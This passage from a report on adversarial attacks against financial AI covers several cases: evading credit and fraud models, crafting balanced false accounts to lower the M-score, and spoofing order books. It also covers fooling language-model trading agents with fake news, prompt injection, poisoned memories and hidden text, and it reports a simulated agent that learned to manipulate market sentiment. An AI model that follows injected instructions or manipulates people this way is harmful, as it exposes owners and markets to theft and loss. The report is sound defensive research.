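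The attack also caused only about 15 extra missed defaults in the stress group and 5 in the calm one. Two other measures, however, changed slightly more in the calm group. Accuracy fell further there, and expected losses rose more, though they roughly tripled in both groups. Baviskar calculated those losses from the model's own predictions, so they rose because the attack made loans look riskier on average, whereas a dishonest applicant wants a loan to look safer.

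### Accounts that balance and still mislead

Full access is a more realistic assumption for company accounts, because investors and regulators often judge them with published formulas. One of the best known is the M-score, a weighted sum of eight accounting ratios. A score above −1.78 suggests a company is manipulating its earnings. The company knows the weights and supplies the figures used to calculate the ratios.

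In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) imagined a struggling company that wants to report higher earnings per share and a lower M-score. These goals conflict, since attacks aimed only at raising earnings tended to raise the M-score too, and attacks aimed only at lowering the M-score usually lowered earnings.

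The accounts also have to balance, so the team worked with accountants and a lawyer to draw up false entries that keep them consistent. For every dollar of invented sales, for example, the company adds a dollar to what customers owe it. It can also move production costs into general expenses, or record maintenance as the purchase of new equipment. At each step, the attack targets whichever goal is further behind. It compares progress on a logarithmic scale because earnings per share can change far more than the M-score and would otherwise dominate.

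The test covered 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. Both numbers moved in the intended direction in 49% to 66% of the reports, depending on whether the attack could change each basic item by 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%. None of the standard attacks did this in more than 13% of the reports.

However, lowering the M-score doesn't always avoid detection. With the 40% limit, the score fell by about 16% on average. That would take a company from −1.60 to −1.87, past the cut-off, but a company at −1.00 would reach only −1.17 and still look suspicious. The simulation also left out audits, which could reveal that the customers were invented.

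Raff and colleagues then checked a second fraud score that the attack had not targeted. It improved in 53% to 56% of the reports, little better than chance. When they added that score to the attack's goals, it improved in 88% to 93%. A regulator could therefore benefit considerably from keeping at least one of its formulas private.

### Lies, trial and error, and crafted inputs

An applicant who invents income is committing ordinary fraud, which lenders dealt with long before machine learning. The model may judge the stated facts correctly, and the failure is that nobody checked them. An applicant who attacks the model also knows which lie to tell and how small it can be. In the credit example, someone who knew nothing about the model might claim to earn £60,000. That would also work, but doubling an income is more likely to prompt a request for payslips than raising it to £42,500.

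The difference is clearer when the altered field has little to do with risk. If changing the stated purpose of a loan from "business" to "home improvement" turns a refusal into an approval, the model itself has a weakness. Checking documents may not help, because the lender often can't prove how a borrower intended to use the money.

Fraudsters also learn by trial and error. Tan and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese payments firm Ant Group, studied falsified transactions from a large online payment company. Attacks in January 2023 doubled the company's loss rate for that month. This is good evidence that criminals falsify inputs on a large scale to get past a fraud model. It doesn't show that they used gradients, and Apruzzese and colleagues would expect most of them not to need them.

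In the same study, a payment account about six months old cost around $42, against $21 for a new one, and more than 60% of fraudsters gave up buying accounts when prices rose. If an attack worked 13.6% of the time, as in Cartella's test, and each attempt used up a $42 account, one success would cost about $310 in accounts. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different systems, but it suggests that such an attack would lose money on a theft of $50 and be worthwhile for one of several thousand dollars.

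Software may make the trials more efficient. Zeng and colleagues describe FRAUD-RLA, a program designed to learn from accepted and blocked payments which kinds get through, and to profit from them before the bank blocks the card. It needs little knowledge of the bank's system. A bank may therefore be unable to tell from its records whether it faced a mathematical attack or a persistent thief.

### What adversarial training achieves

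Adversarial training teaches the model with examples of the attacks it should resist. In the report's earlier notation, the bank looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

Σ max *L*(*f*(*x*′; *θ*), *y*),

where the maximum is over every *x*′ in *A*(*x*), so the model learns from the most damaging version of each record, with its true label. Finding that version is usually too slow, so engineers add a limited number of attacked examples instead. Niewzwaag and colleagues made them 20% of the training data.

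Training on FGSM or PGD raised the AUC against those attacks to between 0.95 and 0.98 on the Lending Club data. These scores are suspiciously high, since the ordinary models achieved only 0.90 on honest applications. The researchers explain that the attacks shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the model can learn to recognise. It also seems that only defaulters' applications were changed, because each model accepted the same share of good borrowers with and without the attacks. Any sign of tampering would then have been a sign of default, whereas in real life many people exaggerate their income and still repay.

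The protection also carried over poorly to other kinds of attack. Training on FGSM or PGD did little against random corruption, and sometimes made things worse. Under the DeepFool attack, the neural network trained on FGSM caught 63% of defaulters, while the one with no adversarial training caught 75%. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results, and Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it when a lender doesn't know which attacks to expect.

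On honest applications, FGSM training barely changed the neural network's AUC and raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 84.8%. It also made the network more lenient, so the share of defaulters it caught fell from 77% to 68%. A lender could largely correct this by resetting the cut-off, but one that watched only accuracy would believe the model had improved.

Pandey's team used adversarial training to cut the success rate of attacks on the payment data by roughly 40%. Tan and colleagues doubt that this method can do much against real fraudsters. They argue that it protects a model near the examples used in training, while a fraudster can change a field by any amount, provided the change is worth its cost.

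They propose that the detector sometimes ignore fields that are cheap to fake. If faking a field costs the fraudster *C* and gains them *U* when the detector uses that field, the detector should use it with probability *C*/*U*, or always if *C* is larger than *U*. For example, if an older account costs an extra $21 and gains the fraudster $60 when the detector uses account age, the detector should use it 35% of the time. The fraudster then gains nothing on average by paying for the older account. A second model uses every field, which keeps accuracy high on honest payments. A large disagreement between the two models suggests that someone has falsified the data.

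In use, the system raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20%, and daily attempts fell by 10% to 20%. These results are more persuasive than a laboratory score. But Tan and colleagues report that attackers moved to other payment platforms, so the financial system as a whole benefited less than the company did.

### Fewer tries and better facts

*Query limits* make it harder to learn how a model behaves. A bank can cap the number of attempts, show customers only the decision and not the score, and lock an account after a few blocked payments. Online eligibility checks for loans need limits too, because applicants could otherwise keep trying different incomes. These measures don't reduce the model's accuracy, but they annoy honest customers who mistype a figure and need to retry. A gang can get around the limits by spreading its queries over many accounts, and a good transfer attack may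 need only one query.

Independent verification removes fields from the attacker's control. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend checking influential fields against outside sources and testing whether an application is plausible and consistent. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) found that adding similar rules, called engineered constraints, protected models as well as retraining them on attacks did.

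Verified facts should make a model more accurate, but checking them takes staff time, delays decisions and creates difficulties for applicants who lack the right documents. Self-employed people and recent migrants, for example, may have good incomes that are hard to confirm. A lender can reduce the burden by checking a figure only when the decision depends on it. The applicant who claims £42,500 would fail if the true income were even £500 lower, so that claim is worth checking against a payslip. Someone whose application would pass at half the stated income can probably go without one. This approach also targets crafted inputs, because an attacker who makes the smallest change that works will end up just inside the cut-off.

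### Evidence from the cut-off

Lenders could use the same fact to find out whether applicants already do this. A lender would randomly sample applications from just inside the cut-off and just outside it, then check the incomes and debts in both samples. People who lie without knowing the model should appear about equally often on each side. If false figures were much more common just inside, applicants or their brokers would probably have learned where the cut-off is. In that case, the lender should verify more fields and restrict eligibility checks before it spends money on adversarial training.

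Fraud screens need a live trial. A bank could give two teams the same budget for accounts and no inside knowledge, and have both try to get staged thefts past all its controls. One team would use stand-in models and query algorithms, and the other would be experienced fraud investigators working by hand. If the team using algorithms got no more thefts through per pound than the investigators, the bank could treat crafted inputs as part of ordinary fraud. If that team succeeded for much less money, after a few dozen payments, the 13.6% from 2021 would be a poor guide to today's danger.

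## Can false market data, news or instructions steer trading models and AI agents?

In simulations, one false news report can often change what a language-model trading agent does, and false news works far better than telling the agent to ignore its rules. Researchers have also misled older models that read only prices, but doing so in a real market would mean risking money on orders that rivals can see and respond to. There is little public evidence that anyone has profited from either kind of attack on a trading model. Thieves did hijack an AI tool as one step in a longer break-in, in which they stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026.

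### Public routes to a private model

Trading models read public information, and outsiders can add to much of it. A trader can place an order in an exchange's order book, the list of buy and sell offers waiting for a match, and cancel it moments later. In a market where few people trade, a modest purchase can move the price. Trading models also read headlines, company filings and social media posts. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, repeat a warning that a dishonest company could disguise bad news in its filings so that analysts' search software misses it.

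Moving a price usually costs more than lying on a form. Suppose an attacker buys 5,000 shares in a thinly traded company, steadily pushing the price from $2.00 to $2.10 and paying $2.05 a share on average. The attacker then sells, which pushes the price back down to $2.00. Fees and other trading costs come to $100.

| What others do before the attacker sells | Price when selling starts | Average price received | Attacker's result |
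|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.10 | $2.05 | −$100 |
| A trading model follows the rise and buys | $2.20 | $2.15 | +$400 |
| Rivals decide the price is too high and sell | $2.05 | $2.00 | −$350 |

The attacker makes money only if the model's purchases outweigh everyone else's reaction, which the attacker can't be sure of in advance. A false post costs almost nothing by comparison, but whoever writes it still has to place a bet to profit from it. Before publishing a false report about the US company Farmland Partners, the people behind it had bet that the company's share price would fall, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025).

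### Attacks on price models in 2020

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Their models read one minute of data and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or barely change over the next ten seconds. They measured price as the average of the prices in the order book, weighted by the number of shares at each price.

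An attacker can shift that average without trading. If buyers want 1,000 shares at $9.98 and sellers offer 1,000 at $10.02, the average is $10.00. An order to buy 1,000 more at $9.98 lowers it to about $9.993, because more of the shares are now at the lower price. The order costs nothing if the attacker cancels it in time, but the attacker needs $9,980 to back it and may end up with unwanted shares.

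The researchers used the gradient to choose orders that cut the accuracy of one Ford model from 37% to 7%. These orders would tie up about $24,000 and made up 0.4% of the shares in the book. Random orders worth over $2 million lowered the model's accuracy by only about three percentage points.

These figures exaggerate the danger. A random guess is right 33% of the time, so the model was barely useful even before the attack. The attacker also knew the model, the correct answer and the whole minute of data, including the part that came after the first false order. Goldblum and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they also tested an attacker who prepares one fixed sequence of orders on a stand-in model. On the Ford data, such sequences made up about 1% of the order book and fooled the other models in 12% to 40% of the tested cases, which those models had all got right before. Nvidia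 was much harder to attack because its shares were expensive and traded less, so each false order made a coarse change.

The computer had largely rediscovered spoofing, in which a trader places orders to fake supply or demand and cancels them before they trade. The US banned it in 2010. The simulation also added the false orders to a recording of the market, so rivals could not respond to them, whereas they do in the last row of the table. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) found that adversarial orders could harm some participants in a simulated order book, but described the market as a toy model.

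In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues avoided the problem of rivals by having the attacker change price data on its way from a broker to a trading firm. The attacker sends no orders to the market, so there is nothing to pay for. However, the attacker must break into the connection or control the broker's systems, which makes the attack more like tampering with a private input.

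The researchers used minute-by-minute prices of large US companies from September 2017 to February 2018. The models took 25 minutes of data, predicted whether the price would rise or fall over the next five, and were right about two-thirds of the time. For each share, the researchers used three days of past prices to calculate one small pattern of changes, which they added to prices from the following six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the price, or less than four cents on a $141 share. In a test on five companies, the models predicted a rise more than 92% of the time, although prices rose in only half of the cases. Random changes of the same size shifted the share of predicted rises by no more than two percentage points.

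Patterns made for one model worked almost as well on the other two, but all three models shared the code that prepared their data, which probably made them unusually alike. The attack was weakest in early February 2018, when the market fell sharply. Retraining on altered data cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but it also cut accuracy from almost 70% to just under 60%, a large loss given that random guessing scores 50%.

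### Altered headlines

Models that read text are cheaper to attack. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes how researchers misled price-prediction models by quoting an influencer's tweet and altering a word or two. Rizvani and colleagues measured what such tricks could cost a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's judgement of whether each headline was good or bad for a company. The attacker could alter headlines on a single day of a 14-month simulation.

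Two tricks made a trading system misread the news. The first replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the system failed to match the news to the right share. The second added words that a web page does not display but software still reads, so the system took good news as bad. FinBERT, a language model for finance, failed 99% of the time on the first trick and 67% on the second. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports that annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 at worst. The system still made a profit, so its owner would probably not have noticed the drop.

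A name altered with look-alike letters is better called an ordinary adversarial input, because it doesn't tell the model to do anything, though Zeng and colleagues classify such letters as a kind of prompt injection. Look-alike letters and hidden text are both fairly simple to counter. Software can convert the letters to standard ones and discard text that a human reader would not see.

The attacker has to write the headline or change it before it reaches the trading system. The investment newsletter klementoninvesting argues that this requirement makes hedge funds hard to attack, because their models usually read real Twitter data or official news feeds, which an attacker would have to hack. The argument is reasonable for professional firms with trusted suppliers, but weaker for the agents that ordinary investors began using in 2026, which may read anything posted in public. According to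 *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September.

### Plausible lies

A second paper by Wang and Saxena, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), assumes an attacker who can only post in public. Their agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to read price indicators and news about 15 US shares and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. They counted an attack as successful if it changed that decision or the number of shares to trade. False information succeeded 62% of the time. Two posts of about thirty words, one reporting a chief executive's arrest and the other a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, worked every time on all 15 shares.

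In a small follow-up test, removing the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to zero, even though the claim was the same. A false set of price indicators succeeded 91% of the time when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12% when it had been about to buy. An attacker also has to name the right company, because posts about one company changed trades in another only 7% of the time.

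Newer and larger models resisted some of these attacks but not all. The two columns below come from separate tests on a few shares, and both used posts that had already worked well against GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Five strong attacks, marked as adversarial | Twelve strong posts, mixed into ordinary news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 45% | Not tested |
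| GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Not tested | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored all twelve posts when they had a warning label, which no real attacker would add. A firm that tests its agent only with labelled attacks could therefore badly overestimate how safe the agent is.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* tested three more recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold their whole holding after one fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cut the market value of the US company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

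An agent that sells on news of a chief executive's arrest is reacting sensibly if the story is true, but its mistake is to act on one unconfirmed post. The simulations may exaggerate this weakness because they did not include a denial from the company or other reports contradicting the false story. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines without weakening the attack, but those headlines were general market commentary. They also did not test whether adding a harmless item of similar length would change trades. In AutoRedTrader, a separate study that used Bitcoin data, 69% of fake items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*.

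Changing a trade doesn't guarantee that the victim loses money. Wang and Saxena ran their agent for two months on six stocks, with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 of borrowing power. Repeated good-news attacks made it commit $16,000 to $17,000 at a time, yet it ended with $1,309 more on average than it did without the attack, because some of the stocks happened to rise. Repeated bad-news attacks cost it $309 on average. The attacker controls the direction of the trade but needs capital and a brokerage account to profit from it.

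An attacker with those resources might itself be a trading program. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) put an agent that could write social media posts into a simulated market. The agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating the tone of its posts.

### Instructions, documents and memories

Prompt injection tries to steer an AI agent by giving it instructions, so the attacker does not need a believable story. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the agent, for example in a customer chat. In indirect injection, the attacker puts them in something the agent will read, such as an invoice or a web page. Both can work because a language model receives its owner's rules and the outside text as one stream of words, and nothing reliably marks which words it should follow.

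Two related attacks can last much longer. Many agents search a store of documents before they act. An attacker who adds a page with the wrong account number for a supplier can mislead the agent whenever a search returns that page. Agents may also keep notes about past work, and a false note can influence them long after the message that planted it has gone. Neither attack changes the model's weights, so checking the model file against a signature won't reveal it. The attacker needs a way to write to the store or the notes, but if an agent saves facts from incoming emails, anyone who can email it has that access.

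Wang and Saxena's GPT-4o-mini agent resisted direct instructions fairly well, with 14% of its trades changed. Messages that claimed special authority were the most effective, changing 23%. Success varied widely between shares, as these attacks never worked on four of them but worked more than half the time on two others.

That 14% is a poor guide to the risk for a payment agent. The trading agent had no tools and could only choose a trade, while a payment agent that obeys a single malicious instruction might send money to a thief. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If ten malicious invoices each had an independent 14% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. Real attempts on the same agent are likely to succeed or fail together, so the true figure could be much lower. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* cites evidence that indirect injection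 still works against GPT-5-class, Claude 4.x and Gemini 3.x models, and an experiment in which Patlan and colleagues planted false memories that made cryptocurrency agents transfer assets without authorisation.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of interfering with trading agents. Each of the two agents had $5,000 to invest in about 100 US stocks over one month of past prices. One chose its own tools and steps, and the other followed a fixed sequence.

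| What the attacker changed | Return of the flexible agent | Return of the fixed-sequence agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.81% | 0.91% |
| News and social media posts | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| The agent's standing instructions | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| The saved record of its trades | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| The holdings reported back to it | 9.83% | −61.02% |

The flexible agent earned 11.59% when it read genuine news, and false news wiped out more than half of that gain. The fixed-sequence agent did better with false news than in its normal run, so its result is weak evidence about harm. Only the false-news attack is something an outsider could do by posting in public. Yan and colleagues call the third attack prompt injection, but they rewrote the agent's own instructions, which is a form of model manipulation. The last two attacks also required access to the firm's systems. The simulation left out trading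 fees, which would have made some losses larger. For instance, the flexible agent made 391 trades instead of 47 after the attack on its instructions.

The 61% loss occurred because the fixed-sequence agent kept receiving a false report that it owned a stock, so it kept selling. Because it was allowed to sell shares it didn't own, it built up a huge bet against a rising market. The flexible agent received the opposite false report, that it didn't own a stock it had already bought, so it kept buying and happened to profit. A faulty connection to a broker could cause either result by accident.

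### What happened at Binance

According to Binance's own investigation, hackers prepared for months before the theft on 29 October. *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that they used fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and internal AI tools to steal $6.34 billion. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B* (Betz, 2026) reports that a compromised employee's computer and an internal AI tool together allegedly enabled the theft.

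The Binance attack was not necessarily prompt injection. Someone who controls an engineer's computer may be able to give an AI tool ordinary commands in the engineer's name. The tool would then work as intended, and the fault would lie in how much it let one employee do. If the hackers had instead hidden instructions in a file that the tool read, the model itself would have failed. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt its systems and retired credentials linked to the affected engineers. This fits the first explanation, but a careful firm would do the same after either kind of attack.

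The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that Binance's AI tool was the only new element in the hack and the other steps needed no AI. If so, the case mostly supports those who expect attackers to use familiar methods. It also shows a risk of giving internal tools broad access, because an intruder who takes over such a tool may gain access to everything it can reach. The same article reports that Binance responded partly by investing more in AI that detects attacks. Limiting what its existing tools can access would address Segal's point more directly.

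### Controls outside the model

A bank can keep outside text away from any system that can act. For example, one model reads an invoice but can only fill in fixed fields, such as the supplier, the amount and the account number. Ordinary software then compares those fields with the bank's records and decides whether to pay. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't trigger a payment by itself. But a false account number can still be entered in its field, so this design works only if the bank has a trusted number to compare it with.

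Separating data from instructions does little against false news. Wang and Saxena point out that existing defences detect text that resembles an instruction, and a fake report of an arrest contains no such text. They argue that no filter can reliably tell a fake report from a true one by its text alone, because both can use exactly the same words.

The obvious remedy is to check data against another source. Comparing prices from several brokers should expose the kind of tampering Nehemya and colleagues studied, as long as the attacker has altered only one feed. The comparison costs money, and small timing differences between brokers cause false alarms. It would not catch spoofed orders, because they also appear in feeds that nobody has tampered with. For news, the sources have to be independent of each other. In Wang and Saxena's tests, posts that merely claimed that several sources agreed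 changed 62% of trades.

Using several models can also help, depending on how they are arranged. In a test on eight shares, Wang and Saxena had three analyst models report to another model, which summarised their views for the trader. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated one another instead, it stayed at 74%, because the debate made the false story look like a consensus. The extra steps needed for the summary take time, however, and news soon loses its value to a trader.

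Spending limits enforced by ordinary software protect the owner no matter what has fooled the agent. If a false post makes an agent commit $16,000 and the price moves 5% against the trade, the owner loses $800. A $2,000 limit on trades that rest on one unconfirmed report would cut the loss to $100. The owner also needs a daily limit, because eight false posts could otherwise cause the same $800 loss. Both limits should use the broker's record of the account, since the agent's record may be wrong, as it was in *TradeTrap*.

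Many designs still lack such limits. Wang and Saxena examined code for seven published trading agents and found no position limit or automatic loss limit outside the language model. None of the seven could send real orders, so anyone using one for live trading would have to write the order-sending code and could add limits there. They also cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for AI models.

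Human approval suits payments better than fast trading. Before paying a new account, an employee can call the supplier on a number on file, and an hour's delay rarely matters. A trader reviewing an agent's order may read the same false headline and approve the order. People who approve hundreds of good orders also tend to stop checking them, so it makes sense to send them only the large or unusual ones. Waiting for approval may slow trading agents less than expected, because TradingAgents, a popular research design, already takes more than four minutes per decision.

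According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, studies of how trading agents handle their inputs generally keep no record of which items each decision used and where they came from. Without such records, a firm could learn that a report was false and still not know which trades had relied on it, which would make it harder to repair the damage.

Most UK firms still have time to set such limits, because few of those surveyed in 2026 let agents trade or make payments.

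### A trial with live feeds

A broker could test current trading agents by giving three copies of the same agent pretend money and the same live news feeds. It would then add false posts to one copy's feed and harmless posts of similar length and tone to another's. All three would still receive genuine news, including any that contradicted the false posts. If the false posts changed many more trades than the harmless ones, and the agent did not quickly reverse those trades, the results from simulations would deserve much more weight. If the agent usually waited for confirmation before trading, the 62% measured on GPT-4o-mini would be a poor guide to current agents.

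Payment agents should be tested separately, by sending invoices with false details and hidden instructions to a bank's working agent, using accounts that the bank controls. The bank should measure how much money gets past all its checks as well as how often the model obeys. Exchanges already have useful evidence about attacks through the order book, because they know who placed and cancelled each order. They could look for traders who repeatedly cancel large orders just after a rival's program has reacted, and calculate whether those traders make money after costs. If hardly any do, rival traders and the cost of moving prices are probably still protecting price models better than any defence inside the models.

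## Could a corrupted model disrupt a critical market function?

A corrupted model could ruin one firm in an hour without stopping the wider market, as a software fault nearly ruined the US broker Knight Capital in 2012. Wider disruption would probably require many firms to make the same mistake at once, because they share a supplier or data source, or react similarly to the same news. AI traders sometimes fail together in simulations, but few real firms let such systems act alone yet.

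### From a wrong score to a stopped market

A wrong output does no harm until it triggers an action, such as a blocked payment or a sell order. Those actions damage the firm's service only if they are large or numerous enough. The market function is disrupted only if other firms can't manage without that service, or if they react in ways that spread the disruption.

| Step | What can stop the error | What can make it worse |
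|---|---|---|
| Wrong output to automatic action | Order and payment limits, human review | Speed, too much trust in the model |
| Automatic action to the firm's service | Kill switches, fallbacks, capital to absorb losses | Late detection, a wrong diagnosis |
| The firm's service to the market function | Substitutes, circuit breakers, central bank lending | Shared suppliers, similar reactions, lost confidence |

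Suppose a corrupted trading model sends 1,000 wrong orders a minute, each for $50,000. In 45 minutes it would trade $2.25 billion. If separate software blocks new orders once the firm's position reaches $100 million, trading stops after two minutes, whether the cause was poisoned data, an altered file or a false headline. Such a limit is much less effective when a fraud screen lets thieves through, because each stolen payment is small and looks normal.

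Lost confidence in a model can do more damage than the original error. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues point out that people quickly abandon an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. If lenders learned that a widely used credit model was wrong about some borrowers, they might stop using it for all of them.

### Four failures of ordinary automation

None of the best-known precedents was an attack on a learned model, but they show how automated errors spread and how markets recover.

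On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US market regulators' joint report, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Many firms' systems then paused, so buyers disappeared. Wang and Saxena note that the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. At 2:45 pm the futures exchange halted trading for five seconds, prices began to recover, and by about 3 pm most shares were trading near their earlier values. A British trader later admitted spoofing in the same futures market.

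Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US share trading. While installing new software in late July 2012, its staff missed one of eight servers. On 1 August an old function left on that server began sending orders repeatedly. According to the SEC, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which then ran the old function too. Knight's customers could send their orders to rivals, and the market kept working, but Knight needed a $400 million rescue within a week. As the failed rollback shows, a bank that plans to fall back on an older model should check that it still works.

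The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives a reason to expect more accidents of this kind. AI is finding so many software flaws that firms will have to install fixes much faster and more often, which will raise the rate of errors.

At 1:07 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in roughly three minutes, then regained it within minutes as the news agency and the White House denied the story. Of the four cases, this is the closest to an adversarial input, because some trading programs read news automatically. But people sold too, and there is no evidence that the hackers were targeting a model.

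A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares on 2 May 2022, but entered an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, which the trader could dismiss without reading them all. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the remaining $189 billion to a program that began selling it gradually. The program had sold $1.4 billion, 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the order. Some European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and UK regulators later fined it £61.6 million.

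Market prices recovered within minutes in 2010, 2013 and 2022 because traders soon saw that the prices were wrong. Knight's losses stayed with Knight because other firms could do its work. Recovery would be harder if several banks relied on the same corrupted fraud or credit model, because the errors might take weeks to show and fewer firms could take over the work.

### Payments held or released

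Fraud screening is the critical use where AI comes closest to acting alone, because a bank's system can block a payment before anyone reviews it. Sanctions screening, which compares names with government lists, tends to rely more on text matching, with AI helping to sort the alerts.

A screen that misses fraud hurts the bank and its customers, but payments keep moving. Holding too many payments is a greater threat to the function. Suppose a bank makes a million payments a day, normally holds 2,000 and has enough analysts to review 3,000. If a corrupted screen holds 20,000, the backlog grows by 17,000 a day and reaches 51,000 after three days. The bank still sends 98% of its payments on time, but the rest may include large transfers to other banks, which may need that money to make their own payments.

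Model manipulation and its accidental equivalent, a faulty update from a supplier, matter most here because changing one file or setting can affect every payment at once. Poisoned data take effect only after retraining, and an adversarial input usually helps only the attacker's own payments. Thieves want payments to go through, so the most likely causes of a mass hold are accidents and attackers who want disruption, such as a hostile state.

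The bank can switch to simple rules or release small payments without review. It has less freedom with sanctions screening, because paying a sanctioned person is illegal. In a 2025 scenario, the Bank of England described an outage at an AI model supplier that left many firms unable to make time-critical payments. The stoppage in that scenario was obvious. If the supplier's model instead held the wrong payments, each bank might spend hours looking for the fault in its own systems.

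AI agents could add to the risk as they start to initiate payments. Payment systems have to give predictable, legally certain results, while a language model may produce different outputs for the same request. Bank of England staff are studying the use of agents in payments, but few firms allow it so far.

### Market-making and liquidity

Trading firms have used machine learning for years to forecast prices. The Bank of England found in 2025 that when firms used neural networks, they mostly put them inside rule-based systems with human involvement. In July 2026 it reported that firms used AI with greater autonomy mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks.

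Adversarial inputs matter most for this function because market-makers must react to prices and news that outsiders can influence. An attacker can make prices fall further by getting market-makers to stop quoting, without making anyone sell. If five market-makers each offer to buy 10,000 shares at every cent below the current price, a sale of 100,000 shares pushes the price down by two cents. If false data cause four of them to stop quoting, the same sale pushes it down by ten cents.

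Exchanges use circuit breakers, automatic pauses that give buyers time to return. After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced one for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down. It blocks trades outside a price band, which for most large shares is 5% above or below the recent average. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. Trading also halts across the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day.

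Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders could not easily value a fund while some of the shares it held were paused. Cecchetti and colleagues nevertheless suggest that authorities may need to use circuit breakers more widely and more often as AI spreads. This makes sense for share trading, where a five-minute delay does little harm. It would not help payments, because pausing them would itself disrupt the service.

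### Margin at clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and promises to pay if either defaults. It collects cash or securities, called margin, from its members to cover that promise. Most clearing houses calculate margin with statistical formulas applied to past prices, and there is little public evidence that any large one uses a machine learning model to set it. AI could still affect margin if a clearing house used it to clean price data.

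The main danger is therefore corrupted historical data. Suppose a clearing house sets margin at the fifth-largest daily loss per contract in the past 500 days. The eight largest losses were £900, £800, £700, £650, £600, £480, £470 and £460, so margin is £600. If a program that removes suspected errors wrongly deletes the three worst days, the fifth-largest remaining loss is £460, and margin drops by 23%.

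A member with 100,000 contracts then has to lodge £46 million instead of £60 million. If that member defaults on a day as bad as the worst one, it loses £90 million, and the uncovered loss rises from £30 million to £44 million. The clearing house would cover this from its other reserves, including a fund that all members pay into, so one firm's default would cost its rivals money.

If false prices instead inflated margin, the error would be noticed sooner but might spread further. Members could have only hours to find the extra cash, and some would sell assets to raise it. In autumn 2022, demands for collateral forced UK pension funds to sell government bonds, which lowered bond prices and led to further demands until the Bank of England began buying bonds.

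Clearing houses compare margin with actual price movements every day and can check prices against several sources. Those checks matter more than usual because clearing houses have few substitutes. Traders can send an order to another broker within minutes, but they can't move all their open contracts to another clearing house overnight. Of the four functions, clearing appears to use machine learning least, and it may be the hardest to replace quickly.

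### Credit supply

Some lenders use boosted trees to score and price loans, but the Bank of England said in 2025 that AI in credit risk management as a whole was at an early stage. Training-data corruption matters most here because lenders learn slowly whether their decisions were right, so a model can stay wrong through many months of lending.

If one lender's model is corrupted, other lenders usually limit the damage. Suppose a lender with 5% of the market wrongly refuses 20% of its good applicants. It turns away 1% of the market's good borrowers, most of whom can apply elsewhere. If the same error is in a credit bureau's score, and lenders with 60% of the market rely on that score, they wrongly refuse 12% of the market's good borrowers. Those applicants would be refused by most of the lenders they tried next.

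Something similar happened by accident in spring 2022, when a coding error caused the US credit bureau Equifax to give lenders some incorrect credit scores for about three weeks. The company said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had changed by 25 points or more. Some of those people may have been refused loans or paid too much for them, but US lending as a whole did not stop.

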